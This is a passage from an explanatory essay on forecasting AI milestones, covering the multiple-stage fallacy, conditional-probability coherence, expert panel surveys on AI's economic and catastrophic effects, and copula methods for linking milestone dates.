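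| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| AGI that learns faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
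| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product of the paper's ten step probabilities is 0.4%. The paper was an entry in a contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a chance of between roughly 10% and 45%. The ten probabilities would need to average about 79% for their product to reach even 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50% chance. Together, these imply a 1.6% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump won. Yudkowsky's first objection, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that the probability for each later stage should assume that the candidate passed every earlier one. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the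 start.

Treating dependent steps as independent can produce a large error. Suppose ten steps each have a 60% chance of success. If they were independent, all ten would succeed 0.6% of the time. Now suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each step has a 95% chance if it is easy and a 25% chance if it is hard. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but all ten now succeed 30% of the time, about fifty times as often. The first success raises the chance of the second from 60% to 80%, and if the first nine steps succeed, the tenth has about a 95% chance.

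Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and argued that they had avoided it. The ten probabilities they multiplied weren't separate guesses, because they assumed, for example, that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, and would also face higher risks of war and regulation.

Critics still found estimates that did not seem fully conditioned on the earlier steps. Much of the 30% risk from war came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. But the earlier steps assume that the world has already expanded chip production massively, perhaps in many countries. Sanders conceded that the estimate might rely too much on where factories are now. Critics also pointed out that better algorithms need less computing power, so it is hard to judge algorithms and running costs separately.

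The list was also one-sided, with five ways for progress to be derailed and none for an unexpected event, such as a military race, to put slow progress back on schedule. Sanders accepted that including such events would give much higher numbers. This seems the most damaging criticism, because even careful estimates of the ten probabilities would not fix it.

Breaking a forecast into stages can still be useful. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* argues that two examples were too few to establish a fallacy, and that businesses get decent results by multiplying the share of customers who pass each stage on the way to a purchase. But a business can measure those shares from thousands of past customers, whereas AI will go through its stages only once, so forecasters can't measure its stage probabilities the same way.

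*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that listing many routes to an outcome is the opposite mistake. Ten independent routes to loss of control, each with a 5% chance, would give a total chance of 40%. If all ten depend on the same failure of safety research, the total could be close to 5%. Anyone who uses a long list of stages or routes should also estimate the outcome directly, then regroup the list into two or three large pieces and check whether the answer stays about the same.

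### A conditional probability is not the effect of an action

In the invented case, the chance of loss of control is 9.7% if rapid growth happens and 4.6% if it doesn't. Most of the difference comes from automated research, which makes both rapid growth and loss of control more likely. An official would therefore be wrong to conclude that preventing rapid growth would halve the risk for a country that would otherwise grow rapidly.

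We can estimate the effect of growth itself by holding the chance of automated research at 60% and changing only growth. If automated research is the only shared cause, the risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8% when growth always happens, and 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 1% = 5.2% when someone always prevents it. Preventing growth would therefore mean giving up an economic boom to reduce the overall risk by only 0.4 percentage points, from 5.6% to 5.2%.

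A conditional probability can even point the wrong way. Suppose there is a 30% chance of alarming AI incidents, and that a strict licensing law would halve the risk of losing control whether or not they happen:

| | Chance that the law passes | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incidents | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No incidents | 10% | 1% | 2% |

Across all futures, the risk is 8.0% where the law passes and 3.6% where it doesn't. The law looks harmful because governments mostly pass it when things are already going badly. Conditional prediction markets have the same weakness.

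McCaslin and colleagues allowed their trees to include events that don't cause the outcome. Experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely, on average, after the "administrative disempowerment" event. That figure combines what the event would reveal about AI with how people would respond, so preventing the event would not necessarily cut the risk by nearly half. The combined figure is right for an official choosing warning signs, but an official choosing a policy needs a question that describes an intervention, such as "Suppose a coin toss in January 2028 decides whether the law passes. How likely is loss of control by 2035 if it does, and if it doesn't?" The coin toss is artificial, but it prevents forecasters from treating the law as a sign of trouble.

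### Conditional answers must average to the unconditional one

The simplest check on a set of conditional answers is that

P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(not R) × P(C | not R).

In the invented case, the overall probability is 0.6 × 8.6% + 0.4 × 1.0% ≈ 5.6%. It must lie between the two conditional probabilities, so if R happening would raise the forecast, R *not* happening must lower it, which people often forget.

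Suppose someone gives C a 5% chance overall, R a 60% chance, and C a 10% chance if R happens. The probability of both R and C is then 6%, which is already more than the 5% for C, so no probability for C if R doesn't happen can make the answers consistent. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake at first, so they checked for it in their survey and asked people to revise their answers. The formula doesn't show which number is wrong. It is best to ask for all four probabilities separately, show the forecaster the mismatch and let them decide what to change, since calculating the fourth from the other three would hide the mistake. AI forecasters need the check too, because earlier research found that language models' probabilities break similar simple rules, according to *Latent Coherence* (2026).

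The check applies to each person's forecasts, and a group's averages can fail it even when every member passes. For example, one forecaster might give R a 90% chance and C a 20% chance if R happens, while another gives 10% and 2%. If both think C is impossible without R, their forecasts for C are 18% and 0.2%, which average 9.1%. But their average answers to the other two questions are 50% and 11%, which multiply to 5.5%.

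Working through the combinations may also change a forecaster's estimate of the overall risk. Seven of the superforecasters later gave probabilities for all sixteen combinations of answers to four parent questions, and for extinction given each combination, while a spreadsheet showed them the overall risk their answers implied. Five kept their original estimate. The other two raised theirs about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether the exercise or the AI news of the intervening months had caused the increases.

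## Learning from panels that answered conditional questions about AI

Several panels have answered conditional questions about AI with probabilities. They link rapid AI progress only weakly to average economic growth, but more strongly to booms and catastrophes.

One forerunner was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. A later forum post, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, compared some of their answers with the inputs to an Epoch AI model that uses the computing power transformative AI would need to estimate when it will arrive. When forecasts serve as model inputs, the model determines how they combine, whereas the newer surveys ask people about the connections directly.

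### Growth and work under three speeds of AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took people about eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

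- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days.

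AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents were told that regulation or social norms could delay the use of an ability. The scenarios are therefore dated by when AI gains abilities, while the outcomes come from official statistics.

Each person gave probabilities for the scenarios, then forecast the economy under each one and with no scenario assumed. These are the economists' answers, with averages for the probabilities and medians for the economic forecasts.

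| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | – |
| Yearly US growth, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Yearly US growth, 2045–49 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 58.3% |

Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The gap between the slow and rapid scenarios in 2050 amounts to roughly 10 million people.

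The other groups gave similar answers. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, AI experts 16.1% and the public 18.1%. AI experts expected the most growth if it happened, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s. Every group's median was far below the 30% a year that some economic models predict.

The timing of the questions may make the link between AI and growth look weaker than respondents think it is. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029. AI that became extremely capable in 2029 or 2030 could hardly raise average growth over those years. For the later forecast, the problem is that the slow scenario restricts AI only until 2030. If AI in that scenario caught up by 2045, growth in the late 2040s could be similar in all three scenarios even if growth depended entirely on AI's abilities.

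Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group recruited for being well known. Economists with less experience and those based in Europe were overrepresented, so the researchers gave more weight to the others. This lowered the economists' forecast of growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, and their forecast of participation in 2050 from 58% to 55%. The change in participation is nearly as large as the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios.

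### Checking the answers for coherence

Karger and colleagues ran seven checks on each person's answers. The most important was whether the unconditional forecast fell between the lowest and highest of the three conditional forecasts, a weaker version of the averaging rule. The team emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check and let them revise or keep their answers. For each outcome and year separately, it then excluded answers that still failed the most important check.

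Another check compared the overall forecast with the weighted average of the conditional ones. According to the published formula, it flagged an answer only if the gap was more than five times the overall forecast. A forecast of 2.5% growth, for example, would be flagged only if the weighted average was above 15% or below −10%. The check would therefore catch typing errors but very few inconsistent beliefs.

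Some checks flagged answers that were unusual rather than illogical, such as growth above 30% or any forecast in which AI pushed an outcome in the opposite direction from the one that more than 85% of participants expected. The emails may therefore have discouraged minority views, although the team told people they could keep any answer they meant. Revisions and exclusions had a small overall effect, lowering the economists' growth forecast for 2025–29 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

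The economists' combined answers are consistent, even though medians don't have to be. Weighting their growth forecasts for 2025–29 by the scenario probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%,

which matches their overall forecast.

### How much of the uncertainty about growth comes from AI progress

Karger and colleagues used the economists' answers to ask how much someone would learn about growth from finding out how far AI had progressed. They measured uncertainty by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For growth G and scenario S,

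Var(G) = E[Var(G | S)] + Var(E[G | S]).

The first term is the average variance that remains once the scenario is known. The second comes from differences in expected growth between scenarios.

To estimate these, the researchers fitted a bell curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth. They had asked for all three only under rapid progress and with no scenario assumed, so they worked out a combined "slow or moderate" scenario from the other answers. They then split each term into the uncertainty of individual economists and the disagreement between them. These are the shares of variance for growth in 2025–29:

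| | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Knowing whether AI progress was rapid would therefore remove only about 5% of the variance in growth, which is equivalent to a correlation of √0.05, or about 0.22. These economists expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth, but they put the standard deviation of growth at about 1.5 points.

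The economists' answers suggest that they disagree about growth mainly because they expect different growth from the same AI progress. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while different views of AI progress account for 0.3%. Even if these economists all agreed on how capable AI will be in 2030, they would still disagree about growth almost as much as they do now. The economist Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

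The 5% is probably a little low. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides the difference between them, and a rough calculation that uses all three medians gives 8 or 9%. The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year, which removes the explosive outcomes that a few respondents expected. Some respondents seem to have pictured a milder version of the rapid scenario, with fast progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

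The link with rapid AI progress looks stronger for a boom than for average growth. In the economists' pooled forecasts, growth above about 4.7% a year in 2025–29 has a little under a 10% chance overall, but a 25% chance if AI progress is rapid. This implies roughly a 7% chance if progress isn't rapid, so a boom is three or four times as likely if it is. These probabilities are a better guide for milestones defined by a growth threshold than the effect on average growth, which would understate the dependence.

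### Do the weak links reflect knowledge or anchoring?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, gives the economists' reasons for expecting little extra growth. Many pointed to the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Others cited ageing populations, trade wars and the years needed to build power plants and data centres. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

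Some economists also thought that rapid AI progress could cause wars, social collapse or a mass exit from the workforce. Their growth forecasts therefore average booms with disasters, which helps explain why rapid progress raises the standard deviation of growth from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. For an official, a 3.3% forecast that averages a possible boom with a possible collapse is very different from a confident 3.3% forecast.

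Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The survey displayed historical growth figures prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on them too heavily. Across the questions in the first LEAP surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that individuals' uncertainty about their own forecasts and disagreement between individuals each accounted for about half of the variation. For economists forecasting growth in 2025–29, individual uncertainty was nearly five times as large as disagreement. We would see this pattern whether the economists had anchored on the same historical chart or simply knew the history well.

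The forecasts for the late 2040s are the best evidence of anchoring. If slow adoption is the main reason growth stays modest until 2030, growth should pick up once companies have had another twenty years to adapt. Yet the economists' median forecast under rapid progress rises only from 3.3% to 3.5%. A shrinking workforce explains part of this, because their median forecast for labour productivity growth rises more, from 3.2% to 4.0%. The effect of adoption on growth may also have passed its peak by then. But 4% productivity growth is still a cautious forecast for a world where AI surpassed people at most tasks fifteen years earlier.

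The weak link before 2030 is therefore mostly justified by the time adoption takes and the years the question covers. The weak link in the late 2040s is probably due more to anchoring. The forecasters' record can't confirm or rule this out, because they were right to expect little effect on GDP by 2026 but have not yet had to forecast growth in an economy where AI can do most work. Researchers could test for anchoring by hiding the historical chart from a random half of respondents.

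### Agreement about research, disagreement about its effects

In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about links in the research-first argument. The main outcome they forecast was the threefold acceleration in effective compute before 2029. With no condition, the median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

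The researchers then asked people to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting about a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR concluded that observing this ability would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

The experts may have barely changed their forecasts because they already expected AI to reach this ability. By the averaging rule, confirming something a person thinks is 95% likely can't raise their forecast by much. Alternatively, they may have thought the ability made little difference to acceleration. The two medians don't distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to also report the probability of the parent event.

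Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that beating people on day-long research tasks, an easier test, would reveal little because many of them already expected AI to do so by 2027. The experts thought threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The two groups disagreed, however, about effects on society. For each of the pilot's four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when supposing a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The relative increases were similar, so the groups largely agreed about how much the risk depended on acceleration while disagreeing about its overall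 level. If both doubled their forecasts, for example, 18% would become 36% and 0.5% would become 1%.

Forecasters disagreed partly because they imagined different scenarios. Experts generally assumed that threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided on this. Superforecasters also expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme changes in energy use. A follow-up could ask separately about acceleration with and without AGI.

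The pilot had eight experts, so the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, and one person can change it noticeably. Only five of the eight had a relevant degree or experience in machine learning research. METR also warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The pilot is more useful as a model for a larger survey than as a source of probabilities.

### Rapid progress and catastrophe

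LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. A higher ratio by 2030 makes sense, because the slow scenario rules out very capable AI only until then. After that, AI could become dangerous in both scenarios. The 0.08% is also so small that a modest change in a few answers could alter the ratio a lot.

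In absolute terms, rapid progress adds less than one percentage point to the risk by 2030 and eight points by 2100. Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median expert places half of the century's risk after 2050. *AI 2027* has AI killing nearly everyone in 2030, much earlier than these experts consider most likely.

The survey also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100. By the institute's calculation, the median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Those who attributed a high share to AI thought it would play some part in nearly every kind of catastrophe, including wars and pandemics. Experts can therefore disagree about the chance of an "AI catastrophe" because they differ on which catastrophes count as one.

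Smaller disasters could come much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Assuming one happens by then, they gave even odds that it would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that year. Some respondents thought such events would lead governments to impose safeguards before anything larger happened. But nobody asked the experts how likely a larger catastrophe would be with and without an earlier disaster. Officials would need those estimates to judge whether a smaller disaster would serve as a warning.

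These figures are not forecasts of loss of control, because a terrorist could use AI to cause a catastrophe while its developers remained fully in charge, and people could lose control of AI without mass deaths. They also do not show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five, since a world with slow progress might differ in other ways.

### Comparing the strength of the links

A ratio makes a link to a rare event look stronger than a correlation does. Suppose rapid progress has a 20% chance, and a catastrophe by 2100 has a 10% chance if progress is rapid and a 2% chance otherwise, for an overall risk of 3.6%. Rapid progress then makes catastrophe five times as likely, but knowing whether progress was rapid would remove only about 3% of the variance in whether a catastrophe happens, compared with about 5% for economists forecasting growth.

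In the economists' forecasts, rapid progress makes a boom three or four times as likely. The experts' link to catastrophe is somewhat stronger when also expressed as a ratio. Superforecasters in the METR pilot considered threefold acceleration a little over twice as likely if they learned that AI could do month-long research projects. These comparisons are rough because the panels, conditions and periods differ, but they suggest that a joint forecast shouldn't assume the same dependence between every pair of milestones. A forecaster should also convert each panel's answers into the same kind of probability before comparing them.

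### A wording error in LEAP's first scenario question

When the first LEAP results came out in 2025, the report stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. In fact, panelists had not given a probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticised how the institute had framed and reported the question. The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then separated three questions that the report had confused:

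1. How likely is rapid progress?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
3. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

LEAP asked the third question, but a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the answers as if LEAP had asked the first.

One set of beliefs can produce different answers to these questions. Take a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. Their answers to the first two questions are both 23%. For the third, the expected percentage of panelists is

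0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

This is the best answer if the scoring rule penalises squared errors, as LEAP's did. If the rule penalised absolute errors instead, the best answer would be 20%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

The institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel, arguing that researchers can score such a forecast in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. titotal accepts that scoring matters but recommends also asking directly for the probability of rapid progress. That seems right, because someone who expects rapid progress and someone who distrusts the panel could give the same forecast of the panel's choice.

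Karger and colleagues used the second wording, so the 14% their economists gave is a forecast of what a panel of experts will conclude. If the panel is reasonably reliable, that figure should be close to the probability of rapid progress itself.

The scenario probabilities are also becoming outdated. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but by late 2026 actual AI systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster can replace these probabilities and keep the conditional forecasts. With probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40% for slow, moderate and rapid progress, the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 average 2.8%, up from 2.5%. Nearly tripling the chance of rapid progress changes the growth forecast very little, so the accuracy of the conditional forecasts matters more here than the exact scenario probabilities.

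### What the panels have not asked

As of December 2026, no published panel appears to have been asked for the full order of automated research, rapid growth and loss of control, or how two of these depend on each other once the third has happened. The closest is an exercise by McCaslin and colleagues in which seven superforecasters gave probabilities for every combination of four events. Those events were different, and the forecasters were not asked about their order.

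The gap matters even if every existing answer is accurate. Under rapid progress, the median economist gives a 10% chance of growth above 7% a year in the late 2040s, and the median LEAP expert gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The chance of both could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, and knowing the exact figure would not show which would come first.

LEAP has asked many of the relevant questions separately. Its fourth survey covered AI's effect on AI research (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*), and its eighth collected forecast dates for both AGI and the rapid scenario. Researchers could check whether people who expect one milestone early also expect another early, but that would measure how opinions vary between people, not how one person thinks the milestones depend on each other.

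In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid AI progress predicted labour force participation of 46.6% in 2050, while the others predicted 58%. The gap suggests that people who expect AI to be more powerful expect larger effects of every kind. It doesn't show what an individual economist would conclude about jobs after learning that growth had reached 5%.

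A future LEAP survey could fill much of the gap with a few extra questions:

- Suppose AI progress to 2030 is rapid. By 2050, which will happen first: two years of US growth above 5%, or an AI-caused catastrophe? The options are growth, catastrophe, both in the same year, or neither.
- If growth comes first, how likely is a catastrophe within the following ten years?
- If AI progress is rapid but growth has stayed below 5% until 2040, how likely is a catastrophe by 2050?

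The last question would test whether experts find a long period of ordinary growth reassuring, as Christiano would and Yudkowsky would not.

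## Joining separate date forecasts with a copula

Forecasters usually have a separate date distribution for each milestone and nothing that links them. A copula can join these distributions without changing any of them, and it requires far fewer answers from the forecaster than a full conditional table. But the copula's mathematical form determines any dependence the forecaster didn't specify, and this can matter more than the answers.

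### Sklar's theorem

Take two milestones, AI research automation (A) and very fast growth (B). Let F_A(x) be the chance that A has arrived by date x, and F_B(y) the chance that B has arrived by date y. In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint forecast can be written as

P(A by x and B by y) = C(F_A(x), F_B(y)),

where C is the copula. Its inputs are percentiles, not dates. If 2032 is the 31st percentile of the forecast for A, and 2033 is the 19th percentile of the forecast for B, then C(0.31, 0.19) is the chance that A arrives by 2032 and B by 2033. For independent milestones C(u, v) = u × v, which makes this chance about 6%.

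The theorem's converse also holds, so any copula combined with any marginal forecasts gives a valid joint forecast. A forecaster can therefore revise the dates for B without changing the dependence. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes modelling AI risks this way. The modeller replaces the distribution for one stage of a process if AI changes how that stage behaves, and changes the copula if AI changes how the stages depend on each other.

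Infinitely many joint distributions fit the same marginals and correlations (Possolo 2010, *Copulas for Uncertainty Analysis*), so these can't determine which copula is right.

The marginal forecasts also have to rest on the same information and assumptions. *Density forecast transformations* (2024) warns that the joint forecast may otherwise be wrong, and AI forecasters could easily make this mistake. The LEAP panel's median date for AGI was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who joined these two forecasts would get a 23-year gap between the milestones, most of which would come from disagreement between the two groups of forecasters.

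### The SHELF procedure

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a set of procedures for turning experts' knowledge into probability distributions. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, describe its copula method, and Oakley (2024), in *Eliciting Dependent Distributions using Multivariate Normal Copulas*, gives the formulas and software. For two milestones, it goes like this:

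1. **Get each marginal forecast.** Each expert writes down a plausible range, a median, and the dates that split the forecast into equally likely thirds or quarters. After discussing their differences, the experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer who had heard them might believe.
2. **Ask for the concordance probability, *p*.** This is the chance that both dates fall on the same side of their medians. A value of 0.5 corresponds to independence, 1 to dates that move in perfect step, and 0 to dates that always move in opposite directions.
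3. **Convert it to a correlation,** using r = sin(π(p − ½)).
4. **Simulate.** The computer draws two numbers from bell curves with correlation r, turns each into a percentile, and looks up the date at that percentile in the matching marginal forecast. It repeats this thousands of times.
5. **Show the experts the simulated futures,** and let them change *p* if the result doesn't look like what they believe.

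Steps 3 and 4 produce a Gaussian copula, which has the dependence of a two-dimensional bell curve even if the marginal forecasts have quite different shapes.

People often find the question in step 2 strange. An equivalent question is "If A comes before your median date for A, how likely is B to come before your median date for B?" The answer is the same *p*, because each milestone has a 50% chance of coming before its median date.

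### A worked case

Suppose a forecaster's date for A follows a bell curve with a median of 2035 and a standard deviation of 6 years. For B, the median is 2040 and the standard deviation is 8 years. The gap between them, B minus A, then also follows a bell curve. It averages 5 years, and its variance is 6² + 8² − 2 × 6 × 8 × r, so

P(A first) = Φ(5 / √(100 − 96r)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

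| Concordance probability | r | Chance that A comes first | Middle 80% of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 0 | 69% | B from 8 years before A to 18 years after |
| 0.7 | 0.588 | 78% | B from 3 years before A to 13 years after |
| About 0.8 | 0.8 | 85% | B from 1 year before A to 11 years after |

The average gap is 5 years in every row. Dependence makes the order more certain because it brings the gaps closer to that average. It also determines how much the forecaster should revise the forecast for one milestone after learning whether the other has arrived. B has a 27% chance of arriving by 2035. At r = 0.588, this rises to 43% if A has arrived by then and falls to 11% if it hasn't.

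The Gaussian copula treats the two milestones symmetrically, so if their marginal forecasts were identical, A would have a 50% chance of coming first for any r below 1. Yet job losses could come before loss of control 90% of the time even with identical marginal forecasts, as in the invented example at the start, and no Gaussian copula can reproduce that. So when two milestones have similar median dates, an order probability from this method reflects little more than the symmetry.

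Asking the forecaster directly how likely A is to come first is a good check on their concordance probability. With the marginals in the worked case, a 90% chance that A comes first would require a concordance probability of about 84%. A forecaster who gives 90% for the order and 70% for concordance should reconsider one of the answers or use a different kind of model.

The bell curves are also too simple. The curve for A puts about 9% of its probability before 2027, even though A had not happened by then. A real forecast would start from the present and probably have a long tail of late dates, but the SHELF procedure would be the same.

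### Why early arrival depends on the choice of copula

The Clayton copula is an alternative that links early dates more tightly than late ones. Its formula is

C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ),

where a higher θ means stronger dependence. To compare it fairly with the Gaussian copula, both need the same overall strength of dependence. One measure of this is Kendall's tau. Imagine two possible futures drawn at random. They agree if the future with the earlier A also has the earlier B. Kendall's tau is the chance that they agree minus the chance that they disagree. It equals 0.4 for a Gaussian copula with r = 0.588, as in the middle row of the table, and for a Clayton copula with θ = 1.33.

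Now suppose each milestone has a 5% chance of arriving by some early date. With the Clayton copula, the chance that both do is

(2 × 0.05^−1.33 − 1)^−0.75 ≈ 3.0%.

Suppose two milestones each have a 5% chance of arriving by some early date, and compare three copulas with a Kendall's tau of 0.4. Under the Clayton copula, if one milestone arrives by that date, the other has a 60% chance of doing so too. Under the Gaussian copula, the chance of both is about 1.5%, so the conditional chance is only 30%. The Gumbel copula links late dates most tightly.

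| If one milestone is in... | chance that the other is too: Gaussian | Clayton | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|
| its earliest 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| its earliest 5% | 30% | 60% | 21% |
| its earliest 1% | 18% | 60% | 9% |
| its latest 5% | 30% | 11% | 50% |

The concordance probability in the top row is the same for all three, so a forecaster who answers 0.7 has given no information about how closely very early dates are linked. But an official worried about being caught unprepared cares most about the second and third rows.

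Tail dependence is the limit of this conditional chance as the dates become more extreme. For early dates under the Clayton copula, it is 2^(−1/θ), or about 59%. Under the Gaussian copula, it is zero whenever r is below 1, so the extremely early arrival of one milestone is hardly any evidence that the other will be equally early. A t-copula has tail dependence for both very early and very late dates.

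There are two reasons to expect some tail dependence between AI milestones. In most scenarios where the economy takes off very early, AI first speeds up AI research, which would also bring other milestones forward. A worldwide ban or a war over chip factories could delay all the milestones at once, which would link the late dates too. These arguments favour stronger dependence between early dates than the Gaussian copula gives, but they don't justify a figure as precise as 60%.

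Finance shows the risk of choosing a copula out of habit. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on how experts judge dependence, cites the widespread use of the Gaussian copula before the 2008 financial crash as an example of poor practice. It adds that many studies using experts' judgements of dependence give no reason for their choice of distribution family.

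### Asking about early dates directly

It is better to ask about the tail than to let a formula decide. One method, which Philipp Arbenz and Davide Canestraro developed for insurers, breaks the question into causes. Here it is with invented numbers for research automation and rapid growth:

| What might make automated research very early | Chance that this was the reason | Chance that rapid growth is then very early too | Product |
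|---|---|---|---|
| A breakthrough in algorithms | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Far more spending on chips | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Something else | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The products add up to 40%, which is between the Gaussian and Clayton figures. The causes must not overlap, or the sum will count some futures twice. Werner and colleagues report that the actuaries who tried the method found it easy. The method also shows why two forecasters disagree about the tail, which a correlation can't do.

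*Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) describes a more flexible procedure. The expert divides a square, with A's percentiles along one side and B's along the other, into rectangles and gives a probability for each. The expert can keep dividing the parts that matter, such as the corner where both milestones are early, and leave the rest coarse.

Each question contains only one condition, and software shows the expert the range of possible answers beforehand, which avoids awkward corrections afterwards. Suppose a forecaster has given a concordance probability of 0.7. The next question might be "If A is in its earliest 20%, how likely is B to be in its early half?" The answer can't be below 25%. There is only a 15% chance in total that A is early and B is late, so B must be early in at least 5 of the 20 percentage points.

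Within each rectangle, the method spreads the probability so that the final copula is as close to independence as possible given the forecaster's answers. This strongly affects the probabilities in regions the forecaster wasn't asked about. If the only answer is 0.7, the method spreads the probability evenly within each quarter of the square. Then if A falls in the earliest 5% of its distribution, the chance that B does the same is 7%. The Gaussian and Clayton copulas fit the same answer but give 30% and 60%.

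### Milestones that may never happen

A milestone with a more than 50% chance of never happening has no median date, so the concordance question is meaningless for it. Most forecasters would say loss of control is such a milestone. They can instead give the chance that each of the two milestones arrives by a fixed date, and the chance that both do.

The invented example in the discussion of conditional questions had a 60% chance of automated research by 2035, a 5.6% chance of loss of control, and a 5.2% chance of both. A Gaussian copula with an r of about 0.5 reproduces these figures, and finding r this way doesn't require a median. To test the copula, the forecaster can answer the same questions for 2050. If those answers require a very different r, the Gaussian copula has the wrong shape for this forecast.

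A harder problem is that the correlation between when two milestones happen may differ from the correlation between whether they happen at all. Fast AI progress could bring forward both rapid growth and loss of control, but loss of control could also prevent rapid growth from ever happening. The dates would then be positively correlated and the occurrences negatively correlated, and a Gaussian copula has only one r for both.

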